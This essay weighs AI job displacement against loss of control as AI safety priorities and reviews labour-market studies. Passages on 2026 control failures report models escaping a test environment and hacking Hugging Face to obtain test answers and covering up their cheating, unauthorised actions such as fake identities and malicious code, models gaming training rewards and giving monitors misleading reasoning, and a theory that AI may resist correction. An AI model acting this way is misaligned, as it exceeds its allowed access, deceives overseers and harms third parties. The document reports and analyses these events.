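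Serious technical failures have also begun to happen. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The journalist Garrison Lovely explained in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* (2026) that the models were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions during the attack. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the same month Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Someone ranking the two dangers by what had already happened might well have put technical failure first that summer.

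### Would new work replace the old?

Many economists doubt that AI will cause lasting mass unemployment, because earlier waves of automation did not. The Industrial Revolution put artisans out of work but also created new industries. Computers also displaced workers while creating jobs in software and online services. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge this history and cite the economists David Autor, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo to explain it.

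The retailer's refund agent is an example of how the process is supposed to work. Refunds become cheaper to handle, and competition pushes the retailer to lower its prices. Shoppers spend what they save on restaurant meals or physiotherapy, and those businesses hire more people. Automation also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, such as checking the agent's decisions in unusual cases. Some of the 400 may find work in those businesses or doing those new tasks.

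Programming has already been through several rounds of automation. In *conflicted on ai politics*, a forum post, a programmer says that machines have taken over much of what programmers spent their time on in 1970. The programmer adds that at companies that rely heavily on AI, machines now do most of what programmers did three to five years ago, and the job is becoming more like management.

Two economists used similar reasoning in February 2026, after the firm Citrini Research published a widely read scenario in which AI causes an economic crisis in 2028. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman accepted that people who lose their jobs or investments would spend less, but argued that lower prices would leave everyone else with more to spend, so total demand need not fall. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years, and he could not think of a case where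 this kind of disruption had caused an economic crisis. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Noah Smith distinguished claims about which jobs AI will take from claims about how this will affect the whole economy. He took no firm position on the jobs, but thought that AI probably wouldn't crash the economy and that governments would know how to respond if it did.

This is a good answer to predictions of permanent mass unemployment, but a poor one to the claim that displacement is harmful, because the people who get the new jobs are often not the ones who lost the old ones. Krugman himself notes that when an industry collapses, some workers lose their whole careers. Hazra and colleagues add that employers are rushing to adopt AI, and that it can automate complex mental work in many sectors at once. If they are right, too many people could be looking for new work at the same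 time, even if enough jobs eventually appear.

The more fundamental reply is that AI could do the new work as well. The retailer, for example, could use another agent instead of a person to check the refund agent's decisions. Tractors, by contrast, replaced farm labourers but could not do the factory and office jobs that the labourers moved into. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms people "at most economically valuable work", and in *"Sam Altman Would Hate It"* (2026), Lovely argues that people would have little hope of competing with such a machine.

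Even if AI were better than people at every task, people might still find paid work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade if each does the tasks for which it gives up the least. If computing power were scarce, it could make sense to save AI for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. But the principle doesn't guarantee that this work would pay enough to live on.

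If advocates reply that AI will also do the new jobs, their argument from probability becomes harder to sustain. Today's AI can displace call-centre workers, but people may still be better at whatever new jobs appear. For human work to disappear permanently, AI would have to be better than people at nearly everything, and researchers fear losing control of that kind of system. Advocates can't describe permanent mass unemployment as near and probable while treating loss of control as remote, unless there is some reason to think such capable systems would be easy to control.

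### Who bears the harm?

Krugman reasons about totals, which can improve even while particular people are ruined. Wang raises this problem for safety by asking "safety for whom?" He discusses a question that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked around the time of the Bletchley summit: when an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs, isn't that existential for her?

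Wang argues that people who write about existential risk treat all of humanity as the victim, so they don't need to ask which people are in danger. Much of the harm automated systems have already caused fell on particular groups while the systems were running normally. For example, hiring software discriminated against women and racial minorities. A system can therefore look safe for the average person while it harms people with little power to object.

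Wang describes AI safety as a "boundary object", an idea that different groups can use together without agreeing on its exact meaning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for instance, covered civil rights, job disruption and biological security under the same heading. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, focused on mass casualties and major financial damage. Wang thinks neither is the correct meaning of safety, so people should openly debate which harms to include and take part in the decision. He suggests that stronger employment laws could be one result.

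Wang also states the obvious objection that the question "for whom?" may seem irrelevant when everyone's life is at stake. Preventing extinction would protect the call-centre workers as much as anyone, and more than a safety net would.

But the objection applies only to catastrophes that affect everyone. Many technical failures and most displacement affect only some people, so it still matters who suffers from them. Even with extinction, people may disagree about how much present hardship to accept to reduce a small risk of it, and those who face the hardship have a claim to be heard. This is a strong reason to consult workers and include their interests, but it gives no reason to rank displacement above discrimination or deepfake abuse, which are Wang's main examples and also harm people with little power.

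### The argument from consent

Even if AI took over nearly all work, never malfunctioned and made society much richer, Lovely would object to how it happened. In his book *Obsolete* (2026), he argues that a small group of people with enormous resources is trying to make everyone else obsolete. He calls this the "Obsoleting Project" and describes its goal as a machine that produces labour itself. In an essay for *TIME*, he called the project "democratically illegitimate". He thinks everyone should have a say in how, when and whether it happens, because such machines would irreversibly affect the whole species wherever they were built. He wants companies to stop pursuing them until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus on safety.

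Lovely takes technical failure seriously. In *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!*, he says that the world is heading for "dystopia or doom", depending on whether the machines obey. He divides the alignment problem into four layers: making machines do what people want, getting people to want the right things, competition between companies, and rivalry between countries. The last two push developers to do only as much alignment as helps them win.

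He concludes that solving alignment is "neither necessary nor sufficient". It is not sufficient because obedient machines could still replace everyone and leave their owners with most of the power. It is not necessary because people could decide not to build the machines at all. In a review that Lovely reprinted in *Obsolete is a Financial Times Best Economics Book of 2026!*, the *Financial Times* reviewer took a similar view of obedient machines, writing that the impact of such AI would be existential even under some form of social control.

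The loss that Lovely describes can begin before anyone is out of a job. In *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (Jacobin, 2026), his review of Lovely's book, Christopher Webb describes a friend who is a software engineer. The friend's colleagues used to discuss hard problems with him for an hour, but now they ask why he doesn't just give the problems to Claude. He still has his salary, but he minds that they no longer see him as an authority.

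It is hard to say what consent would require. Nobody held a vote on the tractor or the power loom, and few people now think those inventions were illegitimate. Lovely can answer that earlier machines replaced some kinds of labour, while this project aims to replace all of them permanently. That answer works only if the project is likely to succeed. A commentary from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, groups Lovely with the prophets on one side of a choice between people and machines. It calls that choice misleading because people still decide how to use AI. But Lovely objects to which people decide. A call-centre worker has little influence over what OpenAI builds or what her employer does with it.

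Consent also differs from protection against job loss. Voters might approve of full automation if everyone received a generous income, and Lovely's objection about legitimacy would then no longer apply, even though the jobs would be lost. They might also reject a technology that would have harmed nobody. His argument is about power and legitimacy, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave outside AI safety even on their broad definition. Stopping the project would prevent both mass replacement and loss of control over such machines, so he does not need to rank one above the other.

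## How much displacement has AI caused so far?

AI has probably made it harder for young people to get into some office jobs, but by late 2026 researchers had not found mass job loss across a whole economy. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reported that US unemployment was 4% in November, the lowest since January 2025. Most of the research is American, and nearly all of it covers a period when AI was much weaker.

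### Exposure, displacement, unemployment and pay

A job, such as call-centre work, is exposed to AI if AI could do, or help with, much of it. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed. Exposed workers will not necessarily lose their jobs, since AI may make them more productive, or their employers may never buy it.

AI has displaced a worker only if she is worse off because of it, so measuring displacement means estimating what would have happened without AI. Most of the disagreement is about that estimate.

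The unemployment rate counts people who have no job, are available for work and are actively looking for it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). A call-centre worker who loses her job to AI isn't counted if she stops looking or takes a worse job. The rate also includes people who lost their jobs for other reasons, such as a waiter whose restaurant closed. And it can fall while jobs disappear. In November 2026 US employers cut 6,000 jobs and the rate still dropped, partly because the labour force shrank by 178,000 people. Economists say retirement and tighter immigration may explain the smaller labour force. Hidden unemployment is a less likely explanation, because the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job also fell.

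Pay and employment can move in opposite directions. If AI takes over the expert parts of a job, more people can do what remains, so employment may grow while pay falls. Bengio and colleagues note that if it takes over the simple parts, pay tends to rise but fewer people have the job. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) therefore advises governments to watch wages, underemployment and workers' share of national income as well as the unemployment rate.

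### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had kept to its 2005–2019 path. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers attributed the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs.

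Only about half of the gap is an actual loss of jobs. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added if the old trend had continued.

The main weakness is that the researchers compared employment with a trend line rather than with employment among similar workers whom AI did not affect, so anything that slowed white-collar hiring adds to the gap between employment and the trend. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of it.

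Suppose an insurer had 1,000 office staff in 2019 and had been growing by 2% a year. On that trend, it would have had about 1,061 staff in 2022 and 1,149 in 2026. But during the boom it hired ahead of its needs and reached 1,150 by 2022. It then stopped replacing people who left, and by 2026 it had 1,100 staff, which is 49 below the trend, even though it hadn't used any AI.

Over-hiring explains why the insurer shrank, but not why it ended up below the trend. Higher interest rates could explain that, because they make expansion more expensive and leave customers with less to spend. AI could also explain it, or the insurer's growth might have slowed anyway, and we can't tell which from the number of missing jobs.

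The timing makes these causes hard to separate. US employers added an average of 491,000 jobs a month in 2021 and 2022. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Any comparison that starts with ChatGPT's release therefore also starts near the end of an exceptional hiring boom.

Burning Glass and RAISE US also compared industries, which is a better test. In industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job adverts for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. It hardly changed across the broader economy. However, job adverts don't measure actual hiring, and the average includes the hiring boom, which may make the recent share look low.

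### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up, then compared workers of the same age across the groups.

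Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left or lost those jobs fell. Employment also fell most where people use Anthropic's model Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. This is the best evidence in the study that AI is at least partly responsible, since there is no obvious reason for a general hiring slowdown to follow that pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still describe their results as a pattern, not as proof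 of cause.

They tested several other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
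| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 (weak statistical evidence) |
| All three | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, although the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020 and may suit factory and construction work better than office work. Adjusting for education halves the gap. This may be because the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates and employers noticed. Alternatively, AI may be especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

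The study accounts for pandemic over-hiring better than a trend line can. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom, returning the two groups roughly to their 2018 and 2019 positions by November 2022. The other 17 points came afterwards.

The main weakness is that the sample leans towards large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the ADP records show a gap of 13.2 points between the most and least exposed young workers. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree mostly on education, health and public administration. Some young people may also have found exposed jobs at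 small or new firms, which ADP covers poorly. The pattern is credible for white-collar industries, but the 19% figure can't be assumed to hold for the whole country. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a shorter summary by the same researchers, adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

A second study, by the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), found a weaker sign of the same thing. They used the government's monthly household survey to measure how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. In occupations highly exposed to AI, the rate was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. The rate did not fall for older workers. Some of the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their old jobs, found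 different ones or gone back to college.

Employers give a different account. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters by the Strada Institute for the Future of Work. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% said their entry-level hiring rose in 2025 and 13% said it fell. But the survey counted employers, not jobs, so a firm that hired two more entry-level workers counts as much as one that hired 500 fewer.

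AI doesn't always hurt young workers. At Bartesian, which makes home cocktail machines, AI now does routine work that senior staff used to do, according to the Los Angeles Times. Senior staff have fallen from half of the company five years ago to a tenth now, and the chief executive prefers to hire juniors who can manage the AI tools.

### Effects across the economy

Employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment hardly affects the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there was no widespread displacement.

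Massenkoff and McCrory reached a similar conclusion about unemployment. They measured exposure partly by how people actually use Claude, and compared the quarter of workers in the most exposed occupations with the 30% in occupations with no exposure. The difference in unemployment between the two groups barely changed after ChatGPT appeared.

The method could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would have clearly detected a white-collar version of the Great Recession, in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%, but it might have missed a small effect. It would also miss any rise in unemployment that affected all occupations equally, and many young people who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation to record. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, but the unemployment figures come from a public survey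 that other researchers can check.

Several other studies found little effect on total employment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes research at Yale's Budget Lab on how workers were spread across occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI had been automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in vulnerable occupations should have fallen, but the mix was broadly stable. This comparison would not detect firms hiring fewer beginners within the same occupation. Bengio and colleagues review national studies from Denmark and the US that found no relationship between AI and total employment. A British study in the same review found that firms highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors.

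Some occupations have clearly shrunk. Business Standard's *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI* reports official figures for 18 occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had named as likely to be affected by AI. Employment in them fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while overall employment grew by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the health sector, the fall was 1.6%. Customer service lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%, which fits the call-centre cuts companies have announced. However, these figures do not separate AI's effect from other causes. For example, radio announcers and disc jockeys had one of the steepest declines after 2022, but they were already competing with streaming services.

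AI may have hurt pay rather than employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 by how much people used Claude for their tasks. They found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations with high use. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The lowest earners lost the most, and there was no significant effect on top earners.

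If AI harms workers mainly by holding down their pay, a study of unemployment would miss most of the harm. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed workers, although pay rose slightly more slowly for people who stayed at the same firm in exposed jobs. Low-paid workers' wages had also grown unusually fast after the pandemic, so their pay rises were likely to slow even without AI. The evidence on wages is less settled than the evidence on total employment.

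Workers who find new jobs can still lose income. Black Enterprise's *Job Market Trends Show Laid-Off Workers Often Take Pay Cuts* (2026) reports that 40% of white-collar workers who changed roles in late 2025 accepted a pay cut of more than 10%, the highest share in at least a decade. Weak hiring for any reason could have this effect. The article also cites a forecast, based on a survey of finance chiefs, of about 502,000 AI-related job cuts in the United States. That is nine times the 55,000 AI-related layoffs of the year before, but only 0.4% of jobs.

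The AI boom also creates work. According to the Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026), data-centre building is one reason US factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms added 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, after both had cut staff in 2025. National job totals combine these gains with the losses.

### Why capability has run ahead of job loss

The first clear effects of generative AI appeared on freelance websites. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that posts for writing, coding and other jobs prone to automation fell 21% relative to posts for manual work in the months after ChatGPT's release. Freelance clients can switch to AI quickly because they don't have to lay anyone off, so these sites are a poor guide to what happens at ordinary employers.

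AI can do far more freelance work than it could in October 2025. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index that month, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. No labour study found a similarly large change over the same period.

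One reason is that the studies lag behind the newest models. The ADP data stop in June 2026, five months before Fable 5.2, and the Yale study stops in 2025. Employers also need time to connect a new model to their systems, check its work and decide whether it is worth the cost.

People use much less AI at work than they could. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but when Anthropic's economists measured Claude's use, it covered only 33%. In healthcare, models could help authorise repeat prescriptions, but the economists didn't find Claude being used for this. They suggest that legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks slow adoption. Their figure leaves out other companies' models, so the real gap is probably smaller.

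Even where people use AI heavily, doing one task faster does not speed up the whole job by as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match either, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of the study.

Suppose a team needs 10 weeks to release a product and spends 3.5 of them writing code. A 180% increase means the team writes code 2.8 times as fast, so coding takes 1.25 weeks. Planning, testing and talking to customers still take 6.5 weeks. A release now takes 7.75 weeks, and the team can produce about 29% more releases a year.

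Whether the programmers keep their jobs depends on demand for software. If customers want 29% more of it, the company can keep the whole team busy. If demand stays the same, it could do the work with over a fifth fewer people. It may shrink the team gradually by not replacing those who leave, as Brinks Home did in its call centres, and then no layoffs appear in the statistics.

These obstacles could shrink quickly, because an agent that completes whole projects can also do some of the testing and planning. The small effects up to mid-2026 are therefore weak evidence that later effects will be small.

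### Is displacement already under way?

AI is probably already displacing some people. The evidence is strongest for young people trying to enter office occupations where AI can do entry-level work, and there are signs of displacement in customer service. This is enough to support the claim that AI safety should include protecting people from economic displacement.

The evidence so far does not justify giving displacement priority based on the scale of present harm. On this evidence, the claim that AI has already put millions of Americans out of work is wrong. The 1.5 million missing jobs are a shortfall relative to a trend, AI's share of them is unknown, and the researchers who counted them say that layoffs are not the cause.

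Advocates can argue instead that much greater displacement is coming, and the jump in scores on the Remote Labor Index makes that a reasonable fear. But greater displacement is still a forecast, like the warnings about loss of control.

The data also affect who needs protecting, because the typical victim so far may be a graduate who never gets an interview, rather than one of the 400 service staff whom the retailer replaced. The graduate has no redundancy notice to show, and both she and the employer may be unaware that AI is the reason she wasn't interviewed.

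## What is the case for keeping AI safety about technical failure?

People who want AI safety to stay technical argue that extinction is irreversible, that nobody can share the gains from AI they don't control, that few people can do the technical work, and that a term covering every harm doesn't help set priorities. These are good reasons to protect technical research but weaker reasons to leave job loss out of AI safety. They also don't address the concern that reliable AI will replace more workers than unreliable AI.

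The writer Claire Berlinski has published an argument with a man she calls Dan, who expects machines to take over so much work that billions of people lose their livelihoods and sense of purpose. In *Why Can't We Just Tell it to Behave?*, Berlinski replies that human survival is much more urgent: "We simply don't know how to control these things." Dan is confident that engineers can build guardrails that work, so the two disagree about a fact as well as about what matters. If he is right about the guardrails, lost livelihoods could well be the bigger danger.

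### Failures of control in 2026

Events in 2026 made Dan's confidence harder to share. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to the test they were taking, and they got them. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported the company's statement that the models had acted autonomously. The models also reached systems beyond Hugging Face, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. OpenAI later brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the incident, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

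Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have described escapes similar to OpenAI's during their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project.

Sceptics blame the people running the tests. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts that the models in the Hugging Face case violated instructions and covered up their cheating, but finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says the humans in charge encouraged such behaviour and then stopped watching for it. The alert on June 27 supports that criticism. But a system that breaks into another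 company while its operators aren't paying attention has still done something they didn't intend, so this was a technical failure whatever the models' inner state. It is less clear how much the incident reveals about more serious dangers, which, as Lovely notes, depends partly on how OpenAI prompted the models. They may have taken an instruction to demonstrate their hacking skills too far.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One reason is that developers reward models for passing tests during training, and more capable models get better at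 cheating to earn the reward. The most advanced models also sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some of the insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

Outsiders can't check what anonymous sources say about unreleased models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic dismissed the concerns. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

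### Lost income and lost lives

A government can pay benefits to a worker who has lost her job, retrain her, or compensate her years later, but it can do nothing for people killed by an AI failure. If humanity loses control of its most powerful AI systems, it may not get a second chance to build them properly. *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, says that such harms "cannot be paid for after the fact".

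Job loss can also do permanent damage, including early deaths that no later payment can undo. Two Goldman Sachs economists used four decades of data on individual Americans and found that workers who lost their jobs to technology could spend most of a decade recovering (Fortune, 2026). Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the employment records of Pennsylvania workers in the 1970s and 1980s with death records. Among men who had been with their employer for a long time, death rates were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. These men may have had more to lose than a young office worker today, and the Goldman Sachs economists think recent graduates may cope best.

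A society that handles one wave of redundancies badly can handle the next one better, while extinction would leave no chance to do better. This is a strong reason to put preventing extinction first, but not to put all technical work first, because many technical failures are easy to reverse. A retailer can correct a wrong refund the next day, while a call-centre manager who loses her job at 55 may never get her career back.

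How much irreversibility should count also depends on how likely extinction is, and people who work on AI give very different estimates. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that it is "a made-up risk" and compared it to aliens landing tomorrow. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told the Los Angeles Times that such forecasts are "prophecies" because each relies on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, disease or manipulation of the climate. They concluded that anyone attempting it would face major obstacles, but that they couldn't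 rule it out.

Franzen thinks that any AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity. Many safety researchers doubt this, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reason why. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and gains resources, so it may resist people who try to correct it, even without any ill will towards them.

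One response to such uncertainty is precaution. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, distinguishes weighing the costs of regulation against its benefits from finding the cheapest way to prevent a catastrophe. The second approach doesn't require a precise probability. But it assumes that a government has already decided to prevent the catastrophe, so it doesn't help decide how much to spend on prevention rather than on displaced workers.

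### What could $1 billion achieve?

Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend on either technical failure or economic displacement. If spending it on technical research cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected 8 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people. If it cut the chance by one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000. Divided among 5 million displaced workers, the same money comes to $200 each, less than a day's pay for someone earning $60,000 a year.

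The economist Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, makes assumptions that give a much lower estimate for research. In his central case, the risk of extinction is 1%, and money could remove at most half of it. He assumes that spending an entire year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove 0.25 percentage points, so on average each $1 billion would cut the risk by about one in 12 million. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

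| Assumed cut in the chance of extinction from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | $125 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| About one in 12 million (from Jones's central case) | About 650 | About $1.5 million |

US government agencies typically value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so research would be good value by that standard in all three rows of the table. But helping displaced workers may save lives too. If the higher death rates that Sullivan and von Wachter found lasted, a worker displaced at 40 would lose between 1 and 1.5 years of life. Five million such workers would lose at least 5 million years, equivalent to 125,000 people dying 40 years early. If $1 billion of well-targeted help prevented 1% of this loss, it would save the equivalent of 1,250 lives, which is more than research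 saves in the last row and much less than in the other two. The 1% is also a guess, so the ranking depends on assumptions about both kinds of spending.

Jones used his model to estimate how much the US should spend to reduce the risk. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, ignoring the welfare of future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly reduced it. The best level also falls to zero if the spending is five times less effective than in his central case. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion that the US should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

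The highest figures are doubtful. In his January 2025 draft, Jones recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years in the central case, or 158% of one year's GDP in total. Yet he values removing all the avoidable risk at only about 60% of one year's GDP, so the spending would exceed the value of the harm it could prevent.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that even if the risk were only about 1%, it would be worth giving up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. But their calculation assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome, which no research programme can do.

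Few governments face a direct choice between protecting workers' incomes and funding technical research. If each of the 5 million workers had lost $20,000 a year in pay, replacing it would cost $100 billion a year. Cancelling a $1 billion research programme would cover about four days of that. The same $1 billion could employ 2,000 researchers for a year at $500,000 each, which may be more than the field could find. Safety nets and technical research compete less for money than for ministers' time and space in bills. That would change if governments spent the $310 billion a year that Jones advises, which is about three times the cost of replacing those workers' lost pay.

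### Sharing the gains requires control

Many plans for a world with little paid work involve taxing the profits from AI and giving everyone an income. They work only if governments can collect the tax from AI's owners and the owners can control their AI systems. *Will superintelligence make a large part of humanity unemployable?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety, says that a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could soon have more material power than any group of people. Whether humans had jobs, or existed at all, would then depend on its goals.

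A companion page, *Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?*, accepts that rapid automation could be brutal for workers. But it suggests that AI able to do most office jobs might soon create so much wealth that nobody would need to work to survive, "assuming humanity is not wiped out". On this view, solving the control problem comes first because the solution to unemployment depends on it.

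The dependence argument doesn't apply to the retailer's refund agent, because a government can tax the retailer and pay benefits to the 400 workers whether or not anyone has solved alignment. The argument is about much more powerful systems, so its strength depends on when they arrive.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argued that the dangers of losing control of AI might arrive soon after AI that causes lasting unemployment, or even before it, because AI would already have to be extraordinarily versatile to keep people out of work for good. Grace (2026) goes further in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, treating the two as basically one issue. If Karnofsky is right, society can't deal with permanent unemployment first and leave control until later. But people can suffer badly from temporary displacement long before either problem arises.

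Being able to control an AI system also doesn't guarantee that its profits will be shared. Under the narrow definition of alignment, an aligned system does what its developer intends, and the developer may intend to keep the profits. Governments could tax those profits only if they had enough power over the developer, and technical research can't give them that power.

### Who should do the work?

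Labour ministries and economists already deal with unemployment, while alignment research is a young field and few people have the skills for it. An alignment researcher who switched to designing unemployment insurance would be taking a job that many others could do better. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety.

This is a good argument against the replacement claim, because alignment researchers who stopped working on technical failure would be hard to replace. It is less effective against the inclusion claim, because a labour economist who joins the field does not take an alignment researcher away from it.

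Critics of the focus on extinction often say that it distracts from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues examined this complaint and found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the boom in AI investment. They added that more investment could pay for work on both future and present harms. Defenders of technical research who accept this reply can't also object that job loss would distract from extinction, unless they can identify a budget or team that has to choose between the two.

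The existing institutions also lack information about new models. A developer knows what its model can do before it goes on sale, while a labour ministry may find out only when employers start using it. The studies of how people use Claude at work relied on data that Anthropic holds. Even if ministries are responsible for dealing with unemployment, they need developers to warn them about what is coming, and the staff who test models for danger are well placed to help.

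### One word for every harm

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. In April 2026 the monitor logged the Goldman Sachs research on displaced workers. The entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Job Displacement Causes Lasting Socioeconomic Harm in the US* (2026), says that AI systems directly caused significant and persistent harm, though it carries a notice that this is not the OECD's official view. But the economists used 40 years of data on workers displaced by technology, most of whom must have lost their jobs before generative AI existed.

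The entry is a small example of what people fear from a broad definition of safety. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators could ask which models were responsible, who was watching them and what OpenAI should change. Those questions make no sense for an average over 40 years. A list that includes both the break-in and the average is less useful for preventing the next break-in and misleads people who want to know how many workers AI has displaced.

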